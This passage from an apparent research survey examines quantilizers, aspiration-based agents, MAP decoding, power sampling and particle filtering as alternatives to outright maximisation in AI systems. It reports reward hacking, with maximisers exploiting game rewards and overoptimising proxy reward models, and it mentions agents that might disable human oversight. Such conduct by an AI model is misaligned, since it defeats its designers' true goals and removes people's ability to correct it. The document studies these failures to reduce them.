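Carey then tested quantilizers on three altered video games and simulations, each with an explicit reward that a maximiser could exploit:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The explicit reward was how far to the right the car was at each moment. A maximiser learned to sit on the right-hand hill without finishing.
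- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to hop forward without falling. The explicit reward was its average ankle angle, which favours leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the explicit reward was the score in the game. Carey subtracted a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and earns points indefinitely. The maximiser trapped it there.

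The experimenter played the 901 Mountain Car demonstrations by hand. The paper reports 3,835 demonstrations for Hopper, although the counts for its two players, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735. The 380 pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by explicit reward and trained a neural network to copy the top fraction q, which ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01. He compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent that maximised the explicit reward.

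The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximisers in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also substantially outperformed the imitator, but those with a larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The results section therefore does not support the abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, or the claim in the code repository's summary that it beat both imitation and reinforcement learning in every environment.

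The pattern doesn't match the theory either. Quantilizing did best in Hopper, but it has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because that is the only task where the implicit reward has an upper limit. Carey notes that the networks only approximate the quantilizer and learn from a sample of the base distribution. The top 1% is about 38 attempts in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which may be too few to learn from.

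The explicit reward was also more useful in Hopper. Human players who leaned further forward tended to perform better, so the reward tracked performance within the range of human play but not beyond it. Limited selection should work in this situation. But at each joint, Carey's Hopper agents applied the average of the movements that the network predicted. The clearest success therefore came from copying good demonstrations, without the random draw on which the guarantee depends.

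### Is sampling just maximising with a cost?

A long-running argument on LessWrong concerns whether drawing from a conditional model is really different from searching for the best action. One side says that the two are basically equivalent, because the sampler behaves like a maximiser that pays a cost for departing from its model. The mathematics behind this is sound. The lottery π that maximises

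average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base distribution

is the exponential tilting of the base distribution with strength β.

The other side replies that this maximises over lotteries, whereas the usual worries about maximisers concern a search over individual actions. One participant proposed comparing two ways of using GPT-3, an early large language model, to get a 600-token essay in praise of a company. The first draws five essays and keeps the one that a classifier rates as most positive. The second searches every possible text for the one with the best combination of rating and probability. The participant expected the first to produce a reasonable essay and the second to produce "good good good good" for 600 tokens. Nobody reported running the test, and searching every possible text is impossible.

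Writing out the penalised score shows where the two procedures part. It equals

the sum over actions of π(a) × [s(a) + (1/β) × log p(a)], plus H(π) / β,

where H is the entropy of the lottery. Without the last term, the best lottery would always take the single action with the highest value in the brackets, as the exhaustive search does. The entropy term rewards the agent for spreading its choices, and a search over single actions has no equivalent, because a fixed action has no entropy.

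For the courier, sampling from the posterior gives a KL divergence of 0.45 from the base distribution. Always leaving the parcel with the porter gives ln 25, or 3.2, and always taking the same ordinary route gives 4.6. All three policies meet the constraints every time, so a penalty for departing from the model favours sampling over both fixed choices. The claimed equivalence therefore supports drawing at random.

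The participants eventually agreed that conditioning solves a maximisation problem over distributions, though the person who had objected still denied that a conditional draw solves one over individual samples. The defender of the equivalence added that the important cases involve conditioning on something extremely improbable, which is a fair point against sampling as a general remedy. If only one plan in a billion meets the constraint, the bound on harm is too loose to be useful.

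### Is a quantilizer a maximiser with few bits?

Another critic argued on LessWrong in 2021 that a quantilizer is, for practical purposes, a perfect maximiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. A 10% quantilizer could then output about 3.3 bits, and a one-in-a-million quantilizer about 20. MIRI researchers had already considered restricting a powerful AI's inputs and outputs as a way to control it and were generally not satisfied, so the critic judged quantilizers a failure as well.

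A quantilizer and a maximiser limited to short strategies can each roughly match the other. Suppose the base distribution consists of random strategies, encoded so that any strategy describable in n bits makes up at least about 1 in 2ⁿ of them. The best strategy of that length is then common enough that a quantilizer with q a little below 1/2ⁿ must do at least as well. Conversely, a maximiser can use a fixed pseudo-random procedure to generate a numbered list of strategies. If the list is a few times 2ⁿ entries long, at least one entry will almost certainly be in the top 1/2ⁿ. The maximiser needs only about n bits to give that entry's number, plus a constant number of bits for the details of the encoding.

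The main reply was that a quantilizer can start from any base distribution. Random motor commands would make a humanoid robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer that started from them would need a tiny q to make coffee. Suppose instead that people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, and that a model learns to imitate them. A 25% quantilizer on that model would do better than the people, with very little selection. The respondent accepted that this is technically equivalent to an imitator of humans plus a superintelligence that can output only two bits, used as the imitator's random seed.

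Put this way, the equivalence is less damaging than the critic thought. With two bits, a maximiser can choose the best of four draws from the imitator (best-of-4), so no behaviour becomes more than four times as likely as it was under the imitator. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of this multiplier. It also equals the KL divergence, measured in base 2, for a quantilizer whose cut-off does not split an action. Twenty bits of selection are enough to pick out a one-in-a-million action from human behaviour, or a short, dangerous program from random computer programs. The critic's argument therefore works against quantilizing random strategies, but the safety of an imitative quantilizer still depends on whether rare human behaviour is acceptable.

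### Aiming for a level instead of a maximum

Aspiration-based designs limit the goal itself. SatisfIA, a research project, studies agents that try to make the expected total of some quantity equal a chosen value, called the aspiration. Ordinary satisficing, by contrast, sets only a minimum, so it still allows the agent to maximise.

Suppose an agent can walk to a market, where it buys either three apples or six, and its aspiration is five. Before choosing, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals that each action could lead to. Walking to the market can yield anything from three to six on average, so five is within reach. At the market, neither option gives five, so the agent buys six apples with probability 2/3 and three with probability 1/3:

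(2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 3 = 5.

In longer tasks, the agent repeats this at each step. It picks either a single action that can match the aspiration or two actions, one that would give too little and one that would give too much, which it mixes in the right proportions. It then adjusts the aspiration for the next step. The project's researchers prove that when the agent's model of the world is correct, the agent can meet the aspiration if and only if it lies between the lowest and highest expected totals that any behaviour could achieve.

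An average alone can be a terrible goal. In the researchers' example, an agent told to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to give the right expected temperature. The algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions. Many different behaviours usually meet the same aspiration, so a designer can also choose among them by other standards, such as less variation in the outcome or a smaller effect on the surroundings. A maximising goal typically leaves little or no such choice.

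An agent with a modest goal can still be dangerous. One LessWrong commenter argued that an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still decide to stop people from interfering, because that is the most certain way to get them. A quantilizer's bound holds for any goal, although the commenter dismissed quantilizers for the same reason. If plans to disable human oversight make up a billionth of the base distribution, a 1% quantilizer has at most a one in ten million chance of picking one in each decision, however useful such a plan would be. An aspiration has no comparable limit unless the designer adds one through the extra safety standards.

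The researchers assume that engineers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the learned world model, which rules out using a single neural network for everything. Decision Transformer, the closest existing design they know of, does not meet this condition. It learns from recorded behaviour and generates actions conditioned on a requested total reward. An operator could request a middling total, which would keep the agent near well-recorded behaviour if such totals are common in the records, but there would be no proof that the network reaches the requested total.

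## Is the most probable output a good one?

MAP selection uses no outside score, so it works well only where the model's most probable output is also a good one. This is convenient to check with language models, because people can compare an output with a human translation or the known answer to a maths problem. Translation research gives strong evidence against choosing the most probable output, but experiments on mathematical reasoning give some evidence for moving towards it.

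### The empty translation

Translation systems have commonly used beam search, which can miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a method that is certain to find it. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number no greater than one, so a partial translation never becomes more probable as it grows. The method starts from the translation that beam search found, explores the alternatives, and drops a partial translation as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete one so far.

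An exact search for a translation model's most probable German output returned an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences in a standard set of English news. For those sentences, the model gave a higher probability to stopping before the first word than to any actual translation. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, exact search scored 2.1, greedy decoding 29.3, and beam search with a width of ten 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, which is largely why its output was usable.

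Suppose a translation model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, which produces an empty translation. A good translation of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a total probability of 0.6^20, or about 0.00004. The empty translation is therefore about 27 times as probable as this one, yet a system that samples would return it only once in a thousand sentences, because nearly all the probability is spread over a huge number of different good translations.

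In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) concluded that MAP selection was more at fault than the models. They compared translations sampled from the models with human ones and found that the samples reproduced various statistics of the human text well, while beam search output deviated from them. They also found that even the most probable translations held so little of the total probability that which one ranked first was essentially arbitrary.

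They did not recommend returning a single random sample. They used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many translations y₁ to yₙ and returns the candidate y with the largest value of

(1/n) × the sum over i of u(y, yᵢ),

where u measures how similar two translations are. An empty translation resembles hardly any of the samples, so it loses even if its own probability is the highest. This is a form of expected-utility maximisation in which the samples stand in for the translations that might be correct. It gave results competitive with beam search, which suggests that the models' probabilities were informative when the system used the whole distribution instead of its peak.

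### Conditioning away the bad peaks

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, pointed out that even a perfect model can have a useless peak if its training data contains a little repetitive noise. Suppose a fraction ε of the records for some sentence are blank, and the commonest genuine translation makes up a fraction m of the others. Blank is then the most probable output whenever

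ε > (1 − ε) × m.

If the most probable non-blank record has a probability of one in 10,000, about one blank record in 10,000 is enough to make a blank the most probable output. A model that learned these records perfectly would still give a blank the highest probability, so more training would not change this.

If a model's most probable output has a fault, one remedy is to condition on the absence of that fault and take the most probable output that remains. Conditioning on length, for example, removes the advantage of short texts, since every remaining candidate has the same number of tokens. Researchers used exact search to find the most probable output of a given length, for translation models and for language models that continue a text. These outputs were more fluent and more relevant than the most probable outputs found without a length constraint.

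Other faults were harder to remove. Yoshida and colleagues found several kinds of degenerate peak in LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and could not feasibly exclude them all using exact search. They instead used a classifier to guide an approximate search away from such outputs, and got reasonable answers from a version of the model not trained to follow instructions. Someone still has to recognise each fault and describe it or train a classifier to detect it.

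### The power distribution

Work on reasoning has looked at a compromise between sampling and MAP selection. The power distribution raises the model's probability of each whole output x to a power α and rescales:

π_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z_α,

where Z_α is the sum of p(x)^α over all outputs. If three outputs have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Dividing each by the total of 0.0722 gives about 87%, 11% and 2%. At α = 1 the base distribution comes back unchanged, and as α grows the distribution approaches MAP selection. It is also an exponential tilting in which the score is log p(x) and β is α − 1, so the model in effect scores its own outputs.

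A common way to make a language model more predictable is to lower its temperature. This raises the probability of every possible next token to the power α, rescales, draws a token and repeats, with the temperature equal to 1/α. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that this draws from the power distribution. Under the power distribution, a next token v has a weight of

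the sum over continuations of p(v, continuation)^α,

whereas at low temperature its weight is

(the sum over continuations of p(v, continuation))^α.

Suppose a text starts with A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation, while B has three equally probable ones, so each complete text starting with B has a probability of 0.2. At α = 4, the power distribution starts with A 84% of the time, because 0.4⁴ is much larger than three times 0.2⁴. Low-temperature sampling starts with A only 16% of the time, because it weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴. As α grows, low-temperature sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks B, while the power distribution concentrates on the text that starts with A. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, note that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even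 for texts of two tokens.

Karan and Du think this difference is valuable for reasoning, because a plausible first step can lead to many mediocre continuations and no strong one. But the example gives no reason to think that the text starting with A is better.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Nobody can calculate Z_α for a real language model, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the relative probabilities of two texts. Their sampler builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and decides whether to keep the new version, repeating this ten times. If the rewrites came straight from the base model, the chance of keeping a new version x′ in place of x would be

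the smaller of 1 and (p(x′) / p(x))^(α − 1).

At α = 4, the sampler would always keep a more probable rewrite, and would keep one half as probable as the current text one time in eight. Karan and Du draw the rewrites at low temperature, which changes the acceptance formula but not the target distribution.

They compared this with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model for correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked. The training problems came from a collection of competition maths. MATH500 contains other problems from the same collection, while HumanEval tests programming. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer per problem. The base column shows results from sampling with the model's probabilities unchanged.

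| Test and model | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

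Without any training, power sampling came close to reinforcement learning (GRPO) in maths for the two Qwen models and beat it in programming. But lowering the temperature, which takes almost no extra computation, accounts for about 60% to 80% of the improvement over the base model in every row. For Phi, much of power sampling's 59.8-point lead over GRPO in programming reflects a poor training run, which barely improved the model in maths and made it worse at programming.

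Plain sampling probably does badly because small errors accumulate. If each of a hundred steps has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, only 37% of answers avoid such a mistake. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power almost eliminates these rare mistakes. This kind of sharpening, which moves probability towards outputs that were already probable, therefore helps when the mistakes are the unusual choices.

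MAP selection is the limit of power sampling as α grows, but the results don't support going that far. Karan and Du got their best maths results at α = 4, with little change for values above 2, and they warn that the most probable answer is not necessarily the best one. Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. When a maths problem counted as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, power sampling did better than GRPO for every number of attempts above one.

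### Faster samplers

The Metropolis–Hastings sampler generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding for a typical maths answer, and it has to make its rewrites one after another. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) replaced it with particle filtering. They drew each token at a temperature of 1/α and used the particles' weights to correct for the difference from the power distribution.

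On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC solved 71.5% of problems and took 1.61 times as long as ordinary decoding, while Metropolis–Hastings solved 70.6% and took 28.3 times as long. Power-SMC matched or beat Metropolis–Hastings in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Power-SMC's speed comes from parallel hardware, so the total computation still grows with the number of answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) instead estimates how each candidate step would turn out by generating trial continuations, and typically takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary decoding.

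The programming scores warrant some caution because differences in set-up can evidently matter as much as the sampling method. Azizi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B solves 64.0% of HumanEval with ordinary sampling, about twice the 32.9% that Karan and Du report for the same model.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these methods work without sampling from the power distribution. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 particles, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the set was equivalent to only about eight equally weighted particles. By the end, the particles descended from only six distinct beginnings. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler also behaved like a search for higher probability. The versions it compares often differ by tens of units in log-probability, and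 under the simple rule above, a version ten units lower would be kept with probability e^(−30).

If the samplers are really searching for probable answers, simpler searches should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues used best-of-n on 16 low-temperature answers, with the model's own probability as the score. They tried several versions of this on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Problems solved |
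|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% |
| Best-of-n by total log-probability | 62.6% |
| Best-of-n by average log-probability per token | 67.2% |
| Keeping the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens | 70.0% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% |

Choosing by total probability, the closest of these methods to MAP selection, did no better than taking a single low-temperature answer. Choosing by the average per token did better, probably because it removes most of the advantage of short answers. The method that checks every 64 tokens avoids the same bias because it mostly compares partial answers of equal length, and it nearly matched Power-SMC. These results fit what Yoshida and colleagues found when they conditioned on length.

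Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution, which let them measure how close they had come. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the training collapsed into overly short answers. The exact power distribution favours short answers for the same reason that a translation model's most probable output is often empty. Approximate samplers avoid this problem because they don't reach the exact distribution. Karan and Du's sampled answers averaged 679 tokens, slightly longer than the base model's 600.

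The closer match did help a version of the model already trained to follow instructions. With it, that version solved 78.4% of MATH500, compared with 76.9% for Power-SMC and 75.4% at low temperature. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 41.0%, while no other method scored above 36.5%. Talwar and colleagues suggest that a model learns from instruction training how long an answer should be. But for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the closer match scored lower in maths than Power-SMC, at 43.6% against 46.6%.

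Zhou and colleagues still see value in better samplers. They observe that a random cut usually falls in the middle of a routine calculation, so the rewrite changes details but not the choice of method. Their sampler cuts where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen sharply. In most settings it beat best-of-n with a similar number of generated tokens, so simple selection may not recover all of the benefit.

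### Harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on AIME, an American competition with much harder problems than most of MATH500. They used α = 4, allowed up to 8,192 tokens per answer, and averaged eight runs for each sampling method. Their standard sampling already sharpened the distribution somewhat, because it used a temperature of 0.6 and removed the least probable tokens. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

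| Test | Model | Greedy decoding | Standard sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.80 | 71.10 | 73.45 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.60 | 75.98 | 78.53 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 |
| AIME 2022–2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 11.11 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 |

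Power sampling raised scores by two or three points on MATH-500 but had no consistent benefit on AIME. Across all 120 AIME problems, the smaller model scored 11.7% with greedy decoding, 9.9% with standard sampling and 10.9% with power sampling. These differences are too small to rank the methods, especially as greedy decoding ran only once and each year of AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to that year's score.

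Power sampling more clearly increased defects in the output. On AIME, 22.4% of responses had no final answer under power sampling, compared with 12.2% under standard sampling, and 13.1% ended in repetition, compared with 6.7%. Repetition is another way for text to be probable but useless, because once a model has repeated a phrase several times, the next repetition is easy to predict. Even on MATH-500, the gain came from solving the same problems more reliably. The smaller model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight runs with power sampling, and 408 with standard sampling.

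Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues had the base model write each answer but inserted the trained model's most probable token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions. This scored 18.4%. When they kept the trained model's usual opening word, "Alright", but used the base model's most probable token at the other points of disagreement, the score was 14.7%, only slightly above the 13.2% from the opening word alone. The base model's most probable token was apparently often wrong at the few points that mattered most, and sharpening makes the model choose that token more often.

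### Many routes to one answer

The most probable text also may not give the most probable answer. In the earlier example, suppose the three texts that start with B reach the same correct answer in different ways. The base model gives that answer 60% of the time. At α = 4, the power distribution gives it only 16% of the time, because it reweights each text separately and each text that reaches the correct answer is less probable than the single text that reaches the wrong one. MAP selection had the same weakness in the courier example, where the good deliveries were spread over sixty routes.

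This matters because a common way to improve reasoning is to sample several solutions and take a majority vote on the final answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight solutions to each problem and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each solution as the power distribution would at α = 4. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The largest drop was for a small Nemotron model on competition maths, which scored 34.1% with the equal vote and 15.7% with the weighted vote, compared with 21.5% for a single ordinary sample.

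In one setting Yang and colleagues examined closely, the weighting raised the average share of correct solutions from 43.3% to 46.4%. But the wrong answers also became more concentrated, so the correct answer went from 13.2 percentage points ahead of the strongest wrong answer to 7.2 points behind it. Because the weights grow with the cube of a long text's probability, one solution can easily outweigh the other seven, and the vote then comes close to picking the most probable of the eight candidates (MAP selection).

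They repaired most of the damage by ranking the solutions to each problem by probability and capping the extra weight given to the top ones. This method beat the equal vote in five of nine combinations, tied in one, and lost by at most one point in the other three. Like a quantilizer, it limits the advantage any single favoured output can gain, though it ranks outputs by the model's own probability.

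### When probability tracks quality

The simplest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the model already leans towards the right output. If there are only two possible outputs and the right one has probability r, the power distribution gives it

r^α / (r^α + (1 − r)^α).

If a problem has only two possible outputs, sharpening with α = 4 raises the probability of a right answer from 70% to about 97%, or lowers it from 30% to about 3%. A test score therefore improves if the test has more problems of the first kind than the second. This would explain why sharpening helps on MATH-500, where these models usually succeed, and does little on AIME, where they usually fail. Real problems have many more than two possible outputs, so the right answer can be a model's most probable output even if the model gives it less than half the time.

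Quality also depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Sharpening removes scattered mistakes, but a mistake that appears in many records can be more probable than any correct output. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that wrong answers tended to have a higher total entropy than correct ones, meaning that the model was less certain of its next tokens. This supports using confidence as a partial guide to correctness in maths, programming and science questions, although total entropy also grows with the length of the answer.

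MAP selection is less suited to tasks with many acceptable outputs. A correct proof can be worded in many ways, but a grader needs only its final answer, so a system can group proofs by their final answers and choose the most common answer. Translations and plans seldom have a short answer to group by. A system can instead compare outputs by similarity, as minimum Bayes risk decoding does.

A robot's plans resemble translations in this respect, but the courier has an additional problem because its plans include a common shortcut, leaving the parcel with the porter. This plan is four times as probable as any single ordinary route, so applying the power distribution to the courier's posterior at α = 4 gives it 256 times the weight of such a route and raises its probability from 6.25% to 81%.

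## Does sampling help when the score is wrong?

Many systems rank outputs with a learned reward model instead of the language model's own probabilities. Because a reward model learns from limited examples, it scores some outputs wrongly, and strong selection by score tends to pick those it scores too high. If these errors affect a random draw less than they affect a search for the highest score, that is a strong argument for sampling. Several experiments on mathematics problems provide evidence on this claim, although some also support a remedy that keeps maximising.

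### Where more selection starts to hurt

Every selection method has a setting that controls its strength, such as the number of draws n in best-of-n. Turning it up raises the average score and moves the outputs further from the base distribution. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) say that inference-time reward hacking occurs when turning the setting up past some point, which they call the hacking threshold, lowers true quality while the score keeps rising. "Inference time" means that the system is choosing among a finished model's outputs, not training it.

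For example, suppose an output's true quality equals its percentile rank by score, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless. The average true quality under best-of-n is then

n / (n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1).

| n | Average rank by score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The hacking threshold here is four draws. At 50 draws, the system does much worse than if it had ignored the score, even though the score is correct for 95% of outputs.

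Researchers had often seen this effect but had rarely measured it carefully, because human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a fixed "gold-standard" reward model play the part of the humans. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gain in gold score is

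R(d) = d × (α − β × log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. The whole gain has disappeared once d is e times its value at the peak, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. Gao and colleagues found that the constants change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. They did not find a law for the amount of preference data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

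The same formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for departing from the starting model (a KL penalty) raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. Stopping the training earlier would have worked as well. Reinforcement learning also diverged further from the starting model than best-of-n did, both in improving the output and in overoptimising it, so divergence alone does not show how close a system is to its threshold.

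Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, the curve of average true quality under best-of-n and similar methods either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This is too general. Suppose outputs are good if they rank between the 50th and 99th percentiles by score or in the top 0.01%, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-6 then returns a good output 93% of the time, best-of-500 about 6% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always. The conclusion holds for best-of-n if quality turns at most once as the score rises. That may be the usual case, but an engineer who has found one peak has to check this condition.

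### Sampling solutions whose steps a reward model accepts

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, argue directly that sampling copes better than search with a flawed reward model. They treat a solution to a maths problem as a state-space model, in which a sequence of hidden states produces a sequence of observations. The hidden states are the steps of the solution, and the observation at each step is whether it is accepted. The language model gives the probability of each next step. A process reward model, which scores partial solutions, gives the probability r̂ of acceptance. Conditioning on the acceptance of every step gives each solution a posterior probability proportional to

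the product over steps t of p(step t | earlier steps) × r̂(step t).

Puri and colleagues approximate this posterior with particle filtering, which grows and resamples many partial solutions. They argue that the posterior's peak, or mode, is more sensitive to errors in r̂ than its typical set.

Sampling helps when the errors are isolated. Suppose a thousand answers are equally probable and all deserve a reward of 0.5, but the reward model gives one of them 0.9. MAP selection always picks that answer because it now has the highest posterior probability. Sampling in proportion to probability times reward picks it 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% if it had been scored correctly.

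Sampling can still fail when the reward model's errors are systematic. Suppose half of the base distribution consists of long-winded wrong solutions and the other half of correct ones, and the reward model gives each step of a wrong solution 0.9 and each step of a correct solution 0.5. Because the rewards are multiplied across steps, their ratio after ten steps is 1.8^10, or about 357 to 1, so a perfect sampler returns a wrong solution 99.7% of the time.

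Puri and colleagues also cite the fact that a density's peak moves when the units change. This doesn't happen with text, because each text has a probability rather than a density. The searches in their comparison also rank candidates by reward alone, so they don't look for the posterior's peak.

### The results at a budget of 64

The experiments used four small language models from 2024 and a process reward model with seven billion parameters. Each method except greedy decoding could generate 64 solutions per problem. The tree search, called DVTS, runs several beam searches side by side. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500.

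| Model | Greedy decoding | Best-of-n | Tree search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Particle filtering solved the most problems with every model. It beat tree search by 6.8 and 8.7 percentage points with the Llama models, but by only eight problems out of 500 with the larger Qwen model, which could easily be chance. It also led on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but only by one or two problems each time.

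Particle filtering also needed less computation. Tree search needed a budget of 128 with the larger Llama model, and 32 with the smaller one, to match what particle filtering achieved with 8.

However, these results do not show that search suffered from reward hacking. Hacking would make accuracy fall as the budget grew, but tree search was still catching up at a budget of 128. In *Rollout Roulette* (2025), the NeurIPS version of this work, Puri and colleagues say the key limitation of search is early pruning, since search may discard a promising partial solution that the reward model underrates. This explanation fits the evidence better. It is also a reason to delay a decision, which a system can do without deciding at random.

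DVTS and particle filtering also allocate their budgets differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. DVTS divides its budget among separate subtrees, while particle filtering can move its whole budget to whichever partial solutions look best. Puri and colleagues also used 100 of the MATH500 problems to compare reward models and ways of combining the step scores, so they made some of their design choices on problems from the final test.

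### What the algorithm samples from

The algorithm that produced these results does not sample from the stated posterior. It resamples partial solutions using a softmax, so the chance of keeping one is proportional to exp(r̂). Sampling from the posterior would require that chance to be proportional to r̂.

If r̂ is a probability, as the state-space model assumes, the softmax selects much less strongly than the stated posterior. A partial solution with a reward of 0.9 is nine times as likely to survive as one with 0.1 under the posterior, but only 2.2 times as likely under the softmax. The largest possible ratio under the softmax, for rewards of 1 and 0, is about 2.7. The selection still accumulates because the algorithm resamples after every step. In the example of the long-winded solutions, ten rounds favour the wrong ones by about 55 to 1 under the softmax, compared with 357 to 1 under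 the posterior.

With many particles, the algorithm approaches sampling from the base distribution tilted exponentially by the sum of the rewards at every step. Completed solutions stay in the pool until the last particle finishes, so the rewards of short solutions are counted again in every extra round. The experiments are evidence for this scheme of repeated mild selection, but only indirect evidence for sampling from the posterior.

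It is also unclear how much randomness remains in the final choice, because the algorithm returns the whole set of particles and Puri and colleagues do not explain how they pick one answer from it. All four of Puri's co-authors also worked on a follow-up, *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its system picks the final solution that scores highest under the same reward model that guided the particles, so it samples to generate candidates but maximises when choosing between them.

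### Particle filters can be overconfident too

Giannone and colleagues found that particle filtering can also fail when the reward model is wrong. Process reward models often give high scores to early steps that are a poor guide to whether the solution will succeed. The filter then copies a few partial solutions many times and drops the rest, including some that would have been correct.

A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

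1 / (the sum over particles of each particle's squared weight).

Ten equally weighted particles have an effective sample size of 10. If one particle has a weight of 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, the effective sample size is about 1.2, so the filter has effectively already narrowed to a single solution. Giannone and colleagues report that success correlated strongly with a high effective sample size.

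In the main comparison, which used 128 problems from each of four tests, particle filtering beat beam search in four of eight combinations of model and test, tied in one and lost in three. On MATH500, particle filtering scored 60.2% and beam search 62.5% with a small Qwen model, while with a larger one they scored 70.3% and 66.4%. One problem is worth 0.8 points, so none of these differences is large. The results don't suggest that random resampling is reliably better than a deterministic search guided by the same reward model.

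During the first half of the solution, the remedy flattens the resampling probabilities whenever the effective sample size falls too low. On MATH500, this raised the smaller model's score from 60.2% to 66.4% and the larger model's from 70.3% to 71.1%. The modified filter beat the ordinary one in six of the eight combinations, tied in one and lost in one. The system evidently does better if it relies less on the reward model's scores early on, when they are least reliable.

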